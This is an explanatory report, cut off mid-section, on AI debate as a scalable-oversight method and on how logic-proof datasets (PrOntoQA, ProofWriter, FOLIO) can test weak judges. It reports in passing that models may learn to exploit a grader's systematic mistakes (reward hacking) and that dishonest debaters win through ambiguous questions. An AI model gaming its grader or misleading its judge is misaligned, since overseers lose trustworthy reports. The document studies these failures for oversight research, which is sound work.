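# Debates over generated logic proofs as a test of judges

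## Debate before a judge, and what the test question must supply

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Researchers have since tested it by staging debates over questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right.

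Short logic proofs are one source of such questions. The datasets PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO contain problems in which a few English sentences logically determine the right label, such as true or false, for another sentence. Only PrOntoQA is known to have been used in debates before a weaker judge.

### Why anyone wants a weaker judge

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works only as far as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when raters cannot do this, training produces models that sound truthful but may not be.

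Irving and colleagues sort tasks by whether a person can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They cannot perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can judge them on sight. The hard cases are tasks whose results a person cannot judge unaided, because the flaw is too subtle or the work too long. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. If a second AI system points to a flaw in a few lines, though, a person can check those lines quickly.

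The supervisor can also be a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses the previous generation's model to grade the next one during training, which they think is a natural way for AI development to proceed. The new model soon becomes more capable than its grader and can then learn to exploit the grader's systematic mistakes, collecting more reward while doing worse at the task. This failure is known as reward hacking.

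The case for debate as a remedy rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who says something false gives its opponent a chance to refute it, and training on the judge's verdicts should favour honesty. They illustrate this with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion program's move is good, but can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, then for a reply to that, and so on until the game ends and anyone can count the score. Because both players are strong, this single game is evidence about the whole tree of possible games.

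Irving and colleagues also offer an analogy from complexity theory, in which the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. Such an algorithm can settle the questions in the class NP if it checks one written solution, and any question in PSPACE if it judges a debate in which both sides play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and most theorists believe it is far larger than NP. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes mistakes at its own small task. Real judges do make mistakes, and Irving and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether the claim about lying holds in a given setting.

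### The protocols and the measure

In the original game, each debater chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments assign the sides instead. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), an earlier Google DeepMind study with the same lead author, starts from a question with two candidate answers, one of them correct. Each of two copies of a strong model defends one answer. They argue for three rounds, with at most 150 words a turn and a private space for thinking that the judge never sees. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The debaters may write simultaneously, without seeing each other's current argument, or sequentially, so that the second can reply to the first. This choice made no significant difference to the judges in that study.

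In consultancy, one model argues for a single answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. The judge may question this consultant before deciding. Michael and colleagues devised this baseline as a worst case of RLHF, in which a rater hears only from an expert who may be lying, and they gave the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, with the consultant defending the correct answer once and the incorrect answer once, so a judge who believed every consultant would score exactly 50 percent.

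That makes consultancy a weak baseline. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) remark that if debate beats consultancy, this shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. In their small experiment, with 100 questions and one judge model, consultancy did worse than having the judge answer alone.

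The other baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees the question and the two answers but gets no help from another model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) show why an experiment needs a baseline like this. They asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, accuracy fell from 85 percent before the debates to 79 percent after them, a drop just short of conventional statistical significance. With GPT-5.2, accuracy started at almost the same level and rose to 90 percent. Without the pre-debate figures, both results would look like successes.

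All these percentages are judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer labeled correct in the dataset. On questions with two answers, random guessing gives 50 percent on average.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to this measure. Suppose that a model freely chooses an answer and the judge always agrees. Judge accuracy will be high as long as the model is usually right, and in their trial on school mathematics problems Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time. Yet nobody has supervised anything. They propose to measure how much better a truthful agent fares with the judge than a lying one:

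agent score difference = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

Here *p*(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. If the judge assigns 0.8 to a truthful agent's answer and 0.6 to a lying agent's, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so honesty has a small advantage. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge reads the same transcript in both cases, and the measure becomes a version of judge accuracy. The objection therefore applies mainly to comparisons between protocols, especially comparisons with consultancy, and much less to a debate score taken by itself.

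### Standing in for a judge who cannot know

Researchers want to use debate in situations where there is no answer key. If correct labels existed, as Kenton and colleagues observe in their 2026 paper, one would train on them directly and skip the judge. But an experimenter testing debate needs labels to tell whether the judge chose correctly. The experimenter therefore picks questions that have known answers but that the judge often gets wrong when working alone, and uses the answers only to score the judge's choices.

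Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, explain the reasoning behind this under the name "sandwiching", a term they take from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. The model under study is more capable than a group of non-experts and less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, and the experts mark the result only at the end. Bowman and colleagues simplify the design by replacing the experts with the labels of an existing test set, but this means they cannot measure how well the model would have done under expert supervision.

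In 2024, Kenton and colleagues simplified further by replacing the non-expert people with weaker models, which is cheaper and faster but may change the result. Carro and colleagues staged debates on ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 percent to 57.6 percent, while weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes became less accurate. Success or failure with model judges is therefore weak evidence of how debate would work with human judges.

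The judge must also be weaker than the debaters, and experimenters have mostly arranged this in one of two ways. One is an information gap, in which the debaters see text that the judge does not. Michael and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about short stories. Human debaters had read the story and the judge had not, and judge accuracy was 84 percent with debate and 74 percent with consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the design with language models as debaters, who could show the judge verified quotations from the story. Model judges reached 76 percent with debate, 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent by direct answering, and human judges reached 88, 78 and 60 percent. The study became the reference point for most later experiments, although Khan and colleagues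 noted that better access to information is only one way a model may surpass its supervisor.

The weakness of the design is that debaters can help the judge simply by fetching evidence. Kenton and colleagues noticed that in the earlier QuALITY results, verified quotations alone had helped the judge more than quotations and arguments together. If so, much of the benefit came from showing the judge some of the text that the experimenters had withheld, rather than from one debater exposing the other's bad reasoning.

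Under a capability gap, the judge sees the same text as the debaters but reasons less well. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should ideally use this kind of gap, since superhuman systems will presumably surpass people in reasoning as well as in what they have read. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate before weaker judges on questions from mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. Debate still beat consultancy, but it had little or no advantage over direct answering.

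Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found a sharper pattern with programming problems and the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. They call the puzzles "logic", though these involve no written proofs. One model proposed a solution, and a critic could agree or disagree. This beat consultancy in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are few, and Elasky and colleagues treat the pattern as a hypothesis.

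*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a capability gap may leave the judge too weak to reason about the arguments at all, so that its verdicts are mostly noise. Something like this seems to have happened to Gemma 7B, the weakest judge in the 2024 study, which did better answering directly than after a debate. An experimenter who relies on a capability gap therefore needs questions that are hard but not impossible for the judge. The difficulty has to lie in the reasoning, since everyone can read the whole question.

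### Deduction as a source of questions

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA to examine how language models reason. In one of its examples, "Fae is a carnivore" follows from "Fae is a cat" and "Every cat is a carnivore" by modus ponens. In the form Saparov and He use, this rule derives *g*(*a*), "*a* is *g*", from the premises ∀*x*(*f*(*x*) → *g*(*x*)), "everything that is *f* is also *g*", and *f*(*a*), "*a* is *f*". Here *f* is being a cat, *g* is being a carnivore, and *a* is Fae.

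A proof step is one application of a rule of inference, taking stated premises to one conclusion. The number of steps in an argument depends on which rules one allows. Saparov and He count the example as one step, but a stricter logician would count two, first from "every cat is a carnivore" to "if Fae is a cat, Fae is a carnivore", and then from that conditional to the conclusion.

Adding the sentence "Every carnivore is a mammal" allows a further step, which gives "Fae is a mammal". The proof depth, which is the number of steps from the given facts to the conclusion, is now two. Two debaters could argue over whether Fae is a mammal while the judge sees the same sentences they do, so a judge who goes wrong has failed to follow the reasoning. Few judges would fail at depth two, but the chain can be made longer.

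A test question needs an answer that is known for certain, and ordinary questions often lack one. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by their strongest judge on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In six of them the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its side. It is hard to say that the judge reasoned badly in such a case. In the example about Fae, the premises determine the answer, regardless of what real cats eat.

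The experimenter should also be able to adjust the difficulty. Debate adds nothing when a task is easy enough for ordinary human feedback to work well, and current models cannot argue usefully about a task that is too hard. Experimenters can set the difficulty between these extremes by changing the proof depth, because Saparov and He's program builds each proof to a target number of steps.

The last requirement is that each step can be checked individually. A judge can reach the right verdict for a bad reason, and judge accuracy alone will not reveal this. If every line of an argument either follows from earlier lines or does not, an experimenter can find the exact line where the dishonest debater broke the rules, then check whether the opponent pointed to it and whether the judge noticed. Saparov and He kept the grammar of their sentences simple so that a program can translate each one back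 into logic and test it. The rest of this report examines how far the logic datasets meet these three requirements and what debates built on them can reveal about a judge.

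## How PrOntoQA, ProofWriter and FOLIO questions are made

A program generates every PrOntoQA question, constructing the logic before the English. The name is short for Proof and Ontology-Generated Question-Answering, where an ontology is a small hierarchy of concepts and their properties. Saparov and He divide the process into four stages, and their question about Fae the cat illustrates each one.

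### PrOntoQA: a walk up a chain of concepts

The program starts by making the ontology. In the example, cats are carnivores, carnivores are mammals, mammals are vertebrates, and vertebrates are animals. Some of these concepts also have a property: carnivores are not herbivorous, mammals are warm-blooded, and animals are multicellular. Links and properties both take the form "everything that is *f* is also *g*", so the property of carnivores becomes

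∀*x*(carnivore(*x*) → ¬herbivorous(*x*))

In PrOntoQA, each concept has at most one other concept directly below it, so the ontology is a single chain of three to ten concepts. Saparov and He ruled out branches to keep the questions from becoming too complex.

To build the proof, the program next picks a concept at random and assigns a named individual to it, which here gives the starting fact cat(fae). It then moves up the chain, using modus ponens once per step, until it has taken the number of steps the experimenter set, in this case two. The first step goes from cat(fae) to carnivore(fae), and the second from carnivore(fae) to ¬herbivorous(fae), since a proof may end on a property as well as on a concept. From the same starting fact, "Fae is an animal" would take four steps and "Fae is multicellular" five.

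In the third stage, a simple grammar turns the ontology into English. The wording varies a little, as in "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Carnivores are mammals". The grammar translates the whole chain, including the parts the proof doesn't use. With the starting fact, the paragraph has eight sentences, and the proof needs three of them. The experimenter can order the sentences from cats upward, which follows the proof, or from animals downward, which makes a reader work through them backwards.

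In the last stage, the program produces the query and the label. It asks about the conclusion of the proof or its opposite with equal probability, so the query is either "True or false: Fae is not herbivorous", with the label "true", or the same question without the "not", with the label "false". A judge who always answers "true" will therefore be right about half the time. The program also writes out the single gold proof for each question in English.

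The label comes from the proof the program has just built, so no human needs to check it. The answer to every question is either true or false, so two debaters can take opposite sides without any change to the question.

### Distractors, and what they leave open

A judge can answer the Fae question, as described so far, correctly without knowing what Fae is. Only one sentence mentions being herbivorous, so the judge can find that sentence and see the word "not" in it. When Saparov and He did not remove this shortcut, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model they studied most closely, got almost every label right.

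PrOntoQA closes this shortcut with a distractor, a sentence that the gold proof does not need. The program invents a concept outside the chain and gives it the opposite property. For Fae, it might add "Every sheep is herbivorous" at a random place in the paragraph. The paragraph then has one sentence with "herbivorous" and one with "not herbivorous", so the judge has to work out which applies to Fae.

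A subtler shortcut remains. One example in Saparov and He's paper asks whether Alex, an imaginary creature called a zumpus, is hot. The proof leads from zumpuses through tumpuses, wumpuses and impuses to dumpuses, which are not hot. The distractor is "Every yumpus is hot". The paragraph has 18 sentences, and the proof needs six of them. Dumpuses appear in three of the sentences and yumpuses in only one. A judge who notices that yumpuses have no connection to anything else can ignore them and answer "false" without following the chain. The same trick should work on any question built this way, because the added concept is always disconnected from the rest. A correct verdict on a PrOntoQA question therefore doesn't prove that the judge traced the proof, though it is good evidence.

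### True, false and fictional worlds

A language model has read a great deal about cats, so it may answer from memory that Fae is not herbivorous, whatever the premises are. To prevent this, the program uses invented names for the concepts, such as "zumpus", in PrOntoQA's default fictional setting.

Saparov and He added two settings with real names. In the true setting, the program draws its chain from three hand-written ontologies, and every statement is true in the real world, as in the Fae example. In the false setting, it links real concepts at random, which tends to produce claims such as "All mammals are cats". The logic and sentence patterns are the same in all three settings, so an experimenter can give the same judge proofs of equal length in which background knowledge helps, misleads or is irrelevant, and compare the results.

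The generating program is public, so experimenters can produce new questions on the day of the test. This is useful because current models may have seen older published questions during training.

### More rules of inference: PrOntoQA-OOD

PrOntoQA's proofs all rely on modus ponens, which is a small part of logic. Saparov and several colleagues extended the dataset in 2023 with PrOntoQA-OOD. OOD stands for "out of demonstration", because the new dataset is meant to test models on proofs that differ from the worked examples in their prompts.

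In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) test small language models on the dataset and list its six rules. One is modus ponens, which they call implication elimination. Conjunction introduction joins two established statements with "and", and conjunction elimination infers either statement from the joined one. Disjunction introduction weakens "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a cat or a dog". Disjunction elimination, also called proof by cases, starts from an "or" statement and shows that the same conclusion follows from each alternative. Proof by contradiction assumes that a claim is false and derives something impossible. The proofs can also be compositional, combining several rules so that the result of one becomes a premise for another.

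Proof by cases and proof by contradiction would make a judge's task harder and also different in kind, because some lines in these proofs hold only under a temporary assumption. A dishonest debater could later quote such a line as an established fact, and the judge would have to remember where it came from. This kind of cheating is impossible in proofs that use only modus ponens, because every line that follows from the premises is true in the world of the question.

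The richer rules bring two complications. First, they can make the text longer. Hsiao and Dutta had to show GPT-2 three worked examples instead of the eight other models got, because proofs by contradiction would otherwise exceed its limit of 1,024 tokens (word pieces). If a judge does worse on proofs by contradiction, the cause may be the rule or the amount of text. Second, the premises in Hsiao and Dutta's version end with the word "Prove" and a statement, so a second debater has no false side to defend. An experimenter could restore one by negating the statement in half of the questions, as the original PrOntoQA does.

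### ProofWriter: facts and rules in plain English

ProofWriter grew out of RuleTaker, an earlier project at the Allen Institute for AI. For decades, researchers who wanted a machine to reason from stated knowledge first had to translate that knowledge into a formal language. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) instead gave language models facts and rules in English and trained the models to decide whether another sentence was true. This training takes many examples, so they used a program to generate them.

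Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020) repaired these data and added new versions in *ProofWriter*. ProofWriter is strictly the name of the model they trained to write proofs, but the datasets released with it share the name, and only the datasets matter here.

The program begins with a random set of facts and rules in a formal language, works out what follows from them, and turns everything into English with templates. Tafjord and colleagues call the resulting list of sentences a theory. One of their theories contains the facts that Charlie is blue and big. Its rules include "If someone is blue then they are kind", "Kind people are young" and a rule that big, young people are quiet. The question is whether Charlie is quiet. He is kind because he is blue, young because he is kind, and quiet because he is big and young. These three steps give the proof a depth of three.

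The final step requires both that Charlie is young and that he is big. PrOntoQA's simple chains have no such steps. A ProofWriter proof can branch, with separate lines of reasoning that meet in a later step, and a judge may have to check each branch before accepting the conclusion.

The questions come in five sets called D0, D1, D2, D3 and D5, with about 100,000 questions in each. The number in each name is the greatest proof depth that any question in the set requires. Questions in D0 only require looking up a stated fact, while those in D5 require up to five steps. Experimenters can test deeper proofs without generating new data, because the datasets store proofs of everything that follows from each theory, whether or not a question asks about it. In D5, some of these conclusions are ten steps from the facts.

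The proofs are easy to store because the theories are small, but there can be surprisingly many of them. Some questions in D5 have more than 3,000. In PrOntoQA, a debater's argument that takes a different route from the gold proof has gone off track. In ProofWriter it may be just as good, so it has to be compared with every stored proof. The depth of a question also depends on which proof one counts. When Tafjord and colleagues trained their model on questions with several proofs, they picked one of the shortest at random.

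These questions can also be difficult without requiring deep proofs. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, a 2021 paper, shows that RuleTaker's rules can express any 3SAT problem. A 3SAT problem gives a list of conditions, each involving three variables, and asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is satisfied. No known method solves all 3SAT problems quickly. The paper uses randomly generated ones to find theories that are hard to reason about for reasons other than a long chain of steps. Such questions might challenge a strong judge who finds a five-step proof trivial, though they would be harder to argue about in 150 words.

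ProofWriter's language is very restricted. *FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) counts 101 different words and 48 sentence structures in it. Statements such as "The dog likes the cow" don't refer to anyone or anything in particular, so they are neither true nor false in any interesting sense, and ProofWriter has no setting that makes its rules agree or conflict with what people know. For one subset, ParaRules, crowdworkers reworded the template sentences of about 2,000 theories, so that "Bob is cold" might become a remark about Bob sitting in the snow and crying. An experimenter could use the subset's 40,000 or so questions to see whether a judge depends on the template wording.

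### When nothing can be proved

A theory often leaves a question unsettled, and ProofWriter has two conventions for labeling such questions. Here is a shortened version of a theory that Tafjord and colleagues print:

- Charlie is young.
- Dave is round.
- If someone is young, they are smart.
- If someone is smart, they are rough.
- If someone is rough and young, they are blue.

Charlie is young, so he is smart, and because he is smart, he is rough. Because he is rough and young, he is also blue, a conclusion that takes three steps to reach. We know only that Dave is round, and no rule covers round people. Is Dave rough?

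Closed-world labels treat the theory as a complete description. Anything that cannot be proved counts as false, in the way that a flight missing from the timetable does not exist. Open-world labels allow for facts that the theory leaves out. A statement is true if the theory proves it, false if the theory proves its negation, and unknown if it does neither. Our theory gives these labels:

| Statement | Closed-world label | Open-world label |
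|---|---|---|
| Charlie is blue | True | True |
| Charlie is not blue | False | False |
| Dave is rough | False | Unknown |
| Dave is not rough | True | Unknown |

If the theory also included the fact that Dave is young, "Dave is rough" would become true under both conventions.

A judge needs to know which convention applies. Most people would say that the theory doesn't settle whether Dave is rough, and under closed-world labels the experimenter would mark that answer wrong even though the reasoning behind it was sound. Kenton and colleagues found the same sort of failure with ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA, but here it is easy to prevent by stating the convention in the instructions.

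The choice also affects how much of an argument can be checked. The dataset stores no proof for "Dave is rough" because none exists. Confirming this requires a search through the rules and facts. Only smart people become rough, only young people become smart, no rule makes anyone young, and the facts do not list Dave as young. The search is easy here, but it covers the whole theory, whereas checking a proof step requires only that step and its premises. Such questions are common in the D5 test set of Tafjord and colleagues, which contains about 8,000 questions without a proof and about 2,000 at each proof depth from zero to five.

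The same difficulty can arise in the middle of a closed-world proof. In the theory about Charlie the quiet, one rule makes people big if they are young and not kind. Under the closed-world convention, that rule applies to any young person who cannot be proved kind, so a judge verifying the step must search the theory for a proof of kindness. Tafjord and colleagues note that they can only partly verify such proofs by checking each step. Open-world theories avoid this problem. They may contain negative facts and rules with negative conclusions, so a "false" label comes with an ordinary proof that the statement is not the case.

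Open-world questions labeled true or false are therefore the better choice for debates in which every step should be checkable. The "unknown" questions could directly test whether criticism alone helps a judge. If one debater argues for "true" and the other correctly argues for "unknown", the honest debater has no proof to offer and can only find the gap in the opponent's proof.

All of this assumes that the generated labels are right, but a few in the original RuleTaker data were not well defined. The most serious problem was a bug that allowed theories with more than one valid reading. For example, given the rules "If Bob is not red then Bob is blue" and "If Bob is not blue then Bob is red", closed-world reasoning equally justifies concluding that Bob is blue or that he is red. Other theories contained negative facts, which make no sense if everything unproved is already false. Tafjord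 and colleagues regenerated the affected theories. To check the open-world version further, the 2021 paper on satisfiability compared it with separate implementations that use standard logic solvers. Such mistakes are systematic, so once someone finds the bug, the program can generate a corrected dataset.

### FOLIO: stories that experts wrote

Computer science students and researchers with training in first-order logic wrote FOLIO, and no program can produce more of it on request. First-order logic is the kind with "for all" and "there exists", used in the formulas above. The work took 980 hours and produced 487 short stories, each with a set of premises and one or more conclusions to evaluate. The paper's abstract gives 1,430 conclusions, and its tables give 1,435.

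For 304 of the stories, the writers opened random Wikipedia pages until they had an idea for a topic, then wrote everything from scratch. For the other 183, more than a third of the total, a program first combined syllogisms into abstract templates. A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All M are P, all S are M, so all S are P". The writers then replaced the letters in the templates with real things and put the result into natural English.

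One story from the Wikipedia group is about wild turkeys. Every wild turkey is one of six types, Tom is a wild turkey, and the premises rule out five of the types for him. The only type left is Ocellated, so "Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey" is true and "Tom is an Eastern wild turkey" is false. "Joey is a wild turkey" is unknown because the story does not mention Joey. FOLIO uses these open-world labels throughout.

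Each sentence comes with a formula. The premise about the six types begins

∀*x*(WildTurkey(*x*) → (EasternWildTurkey(*x*) ∨ OsceolaWildTurkey(*x*) ∨ …))

and goes on to list the other four, with ∨ standing for "or". Reasoning by elimination like this is beyond anything in PrOntoQA. FOLIO's vocabulary is also much larger, at 4,351 words.

FOLIO gives experimenters less control over the questions. Most conclusions from the Wikipedia group need between one and five premises, and most from the template group need between five and eight. Experimenters can select shorter or longer arguments, but the longer ones also differ in source and style, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. Experimenters also can't set how familiar the content is. Schoelkopf and colleagues wanted the stories to be realistic, and they had the 39.2 percent of first drafts with problems of accuracy or bias rewritten.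 A judge who knows the subject may therefore be able to guess some answers without reading the premises.

Jia tried to fill the gap with a generator. In *FOL2NS* (2026), she fine-tuned the language model T5 on FOLIO's pairs of formulas and sentences, then had it translate more than 3,000 randomly generated formulas into English. The output was nearly always grammatical. But on the more complex patterns, fewer than half of the sentences she examined kept the full logical structure, and the model often turned "one or the other but not both" into a plain "or". Current models would probably do better than T5, which is small and old, but a generator for this purpose has to be almost perfect, because a sentence that changes the logic also changes the right answer.

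### How far to trust FOLIO's labels

The writers assigned the labels, and Schoelkopf and colleagues then checked them with an inference engine, a program that determines from the premises' formulas whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown. They also compared sentences with formulas by hand and added missing background premises, such as that if place A is inside B and B is inside C, then A is inside C.

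The weak point is the translation from English to logic, because an inference engine checks only the formulas. If a formula misstates its sentence, the engine can confirm a label that is wrong for the English text, which is what the judge reads in a debate.

Later researchers found that this happened, and also that some labels do not match their formulas. *LINC* (2023), which introduced a system pairing language models with a theorem prover, reports faults in 22 of 204 validation examples. Eight had labels that contradicted what the formulas imply, and the rest had unbalanced parentheses or unequal numbers of premises and formulas. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a mislabeled example in the training data, suggested that a badly translated premise was the cause, and listed six more examples with similar problems.

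*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough audit so far. Two reviewers with training in logic went through the validation data, checked each other's work and discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They found incorrect formulas in 117 of 275 items (42.5 percent). In 29 of these the formula was not well formed, and in the other 88 it was well formed but had a different meaning from the English. In 17.8 percent of the items, the English allowed more than one defensible translation.

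The labels are more accurate than the formulas. Brunello and colleagues ran the original formulas through an automatic solver, which disagreed with the given label 18 percent of the time, but they attribute this largely to bad formulas. They corrected only 17 labels. They call this 8.4 percent of the dataset, which fits the 203 validation examples that Schoelkopf and colleagues report. Out of 275, it would be about 6 percent. Results from human test-takers are roughly consistent with this. Computer science students who knew first-order logic agreed with the labels on 96 percent of the test set, while community college and high school students agreed on 62 percent. The 62 percent figure is encouraging for anyone looking for questions that a non-expert judge often gets wrong.

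What would an error rate of this size do to an experiment? Suppose that 8 percent of the labels are wrong, that the errors are unrelated to how well the judge does, and that each debate offers two answers, one of which is really right. A judge who is right 90 percent of the time will then score

0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836,

or 83.6 percent, because the second term counts the cases where a wrong verdict happens to match a wrong label. A better protocol that raises the judge's real accuracy to 95 percent would produce a score of 87.8 percent. The better protocol still comes out ahead, but a gain of 5 points looks like 4.2, and even a perfect judge cannot score above 92. In practice the errors probably cluster in the confusing stories, where judges also struggle, so the true effect could be larger or smaller. The corrected validation data that Brunello and colleagues have released are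 the obvious starting point for a FOLIO debate.

### Proofs for FOLIO, added later

The original FOLIO has premises, conclusions, formulas and labels, but no step-by-step proofs. *P-FOLIO* (2024) adds 1,430 proofs written by experts. About a quarter of them have more than five steps, and 4 percent have more than ten. The writers could not use proof by contradiction or proof by cases, so no line depends on a temporary assumption, but this rules out some natural arguments.

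Each step consists of a statement, a list of the premises or earlier steps that support it, and the name of the rule. In one example, the statement to be judged is that the LG34, a computer monitor, does not have a resolution of 1080p. The premises are that the LG34 is in the lab, that all monitors in the lab sell below their original price, and that any monitor that sells below its original price has a resolution of 1080p. The first step is that the LG34 sells below its original price. The second is that it has a resolution of 1080p, so the statement to be judged is false.

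The example comes from *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), in which Ansari and Liza tested the proofs. They left out questions labeled unknown, which have no definite target to prove. For the remaining 386 proofs, a language model translated each step into a formula, and a solver checked whether the formula followed from the premises the writer had cited. Only 202 proofs (52.3 percent) passed at every step.

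Incomplete citations are common in *P-FOLIO*, but outright bad reasoning is rare. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 followed once the solver could use all the premises of the story. In most of these cases, the writer had reached a correct statement but cited too little support for it, or the wrong support. Ansari and Liza examined the remaining 39 by hand and traced 21 to human reasoning errors, 11 to the translation into logic and 7 to errors in the dataset. The check is also imperfect, since four steps in a sample of 50 that had passed had translations that did not match the English.

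Those incomplete citations matter in a debate experiment because a debater could correctly object that the premises cited for a step in the gold proof do not support it, even though the conclusion is true. An experimenter using these proofs as an answer key would then have to decide whether a judge who accepted the objection had made a mistake. This problem is rare with generated proofs because the program records exactly which premises it used. The table lists the practical differences between the three datasets.

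| | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | A program, with a grammar | A program, with templates; crowdworkers reworded a subset | Trained writers; a program supplied templates for 183 of 487 stories |
| Source of the label | The proof that the program built | Deduction from the generated facts and rules | The writers, followed by a check with an inference engine |
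| Stored proof | One for each question | All proofs, for questions that have any | None in the original; human-written ones in *P-FOLIO* |
| Depth control | The experimenter sets the number of steps | Question sets with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Selection from existing stories only |
| Content control | True, false or fictional | None | None; most stories fit the real world |
| Generator available | Yes | Listed as unavailable by Saparov and He in 2022; the data are public | No |

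## Checking each step and writing the false argument

A program can translate PrOntoQA's sentences back into logic, which let Saparov and He check the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-3 models line by line. An experimenter could check a debater's proof the same way and use the checker when writing false arguments with a flaw at a known line.

### Turning sentences back into formulas

The checker needs the premises, the gold proof and the argument under test. It parses every sentence with the grammar that produced the question, so "Cats are carnivores" and "Every cat is a carnivore" both become

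∀*x*(cat(*x*) → carnivore(*x*))

If a sentence in the argument does not fit the grammar, the checker counts that step as wrong.

The checker then works through the argument from the top, keeping a list of what the argument has established so far. A sentence that repeats a premise or an earlier conclusion passes at once. For a new claim about an individual, such as "Fae is a carnivore", the checker searches backwards. It finds a rule with that conclusion, such as "Each cat is a carnivore", and then tries to show that Fae is a cat. If neither the premises nor the list contains that fact, it looks for a rule that would make Fae a cat, and so on. For a new general claim, such as "Every cat is a mammal", it looks for a series of premises that leads from cats to mammals. If the search fails, the checker marks the step invalid. Otherwise it adds the sentence to the list, and later sentences may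 rely on it.

The search covers all the premises, including ones the writer never mentioned. This is more lenient than Ansari and Liza's test of the expert proofs in *P-FOLIO*, which required each step to follow from the premises its writer had cited.

### Classifying a step

Saparov and He classify each step by validity, atomicity and utility. A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the gold proofs use, which in PrOntoQA means modus ponens. It is broadly valid if it needs another rule. They checked for only one such rule, which combines two general statements, so that "Cats are carnivores" and "Carnivores are mammals" give "Cats are mammals". Any other step is invalid.

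A step is atomic if it follows by exactly one application of a rule. Saparov and He count restating a premise as a step of its own, so going from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" without first stating that cats are carnivores is a non-atomic step. A step that skips an intermediate conclusion is also non-atomic.

For utility, Saparov and He call a step misleading if it goes from a statement in the gold proof to one outside it, and correct otherwise. The table adapts their examples, which all concern whether Fae is herbivorous.

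| Class | What the argument has so far | Next sentence | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly valid, atomic, correct ("canonical") | Fae is a carnivore; every carnivore is not herbivorous | Fae is not herbivorous | One use of modus ponens, on the way to the answer |
| Strictly valid, atomic, misleading | Fae is a carnivore; every carnivore is a mammal | Fae is a mammal | True, but it leads away from the answer |
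| Strictly valid, non-atomic, correct | Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | The writer left out the rule about cats |
| Broadly valid, correct | Fae is a cat | Every cat is not herbivorous | Two rules merged into one |
| Invalid | Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | A premise turned back to front |

A step can count as "correct" even when it follows a wrong turn. Suppose that a writer takes a wrong turn to "Fae is a mammal" and then goes on to "Fae is a vertebrate". The first step counts as misleading, but the second counts as "correct" because it starts from a statement outside the gold proof and so doesn't meet the definition of misleading.

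On five-step questions with invented names, about 93 percent of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid and about 6 percent were invalid. In the proofs that failed, the first step that wasn't canonical was usually misleading (true but unhelpful) and rarely false. After a misleading step, the model often failed to return to the correct proof.

These results are from 2022, and models have changed a great deal since then, but it is still useful to check the steps as well as the label. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) reports an 18-month study of frontier models on PrOntoQA, which ended in June 2025 and again examined whether each response contained all the required steps.

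### Marking a whole proof

A proof passes if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the right conclusion. An invalid sentence that is not on the path does no harm. Saparov and He define four measures, each of which is the share of a model's proofs that pass under a different idea of "acceptable":
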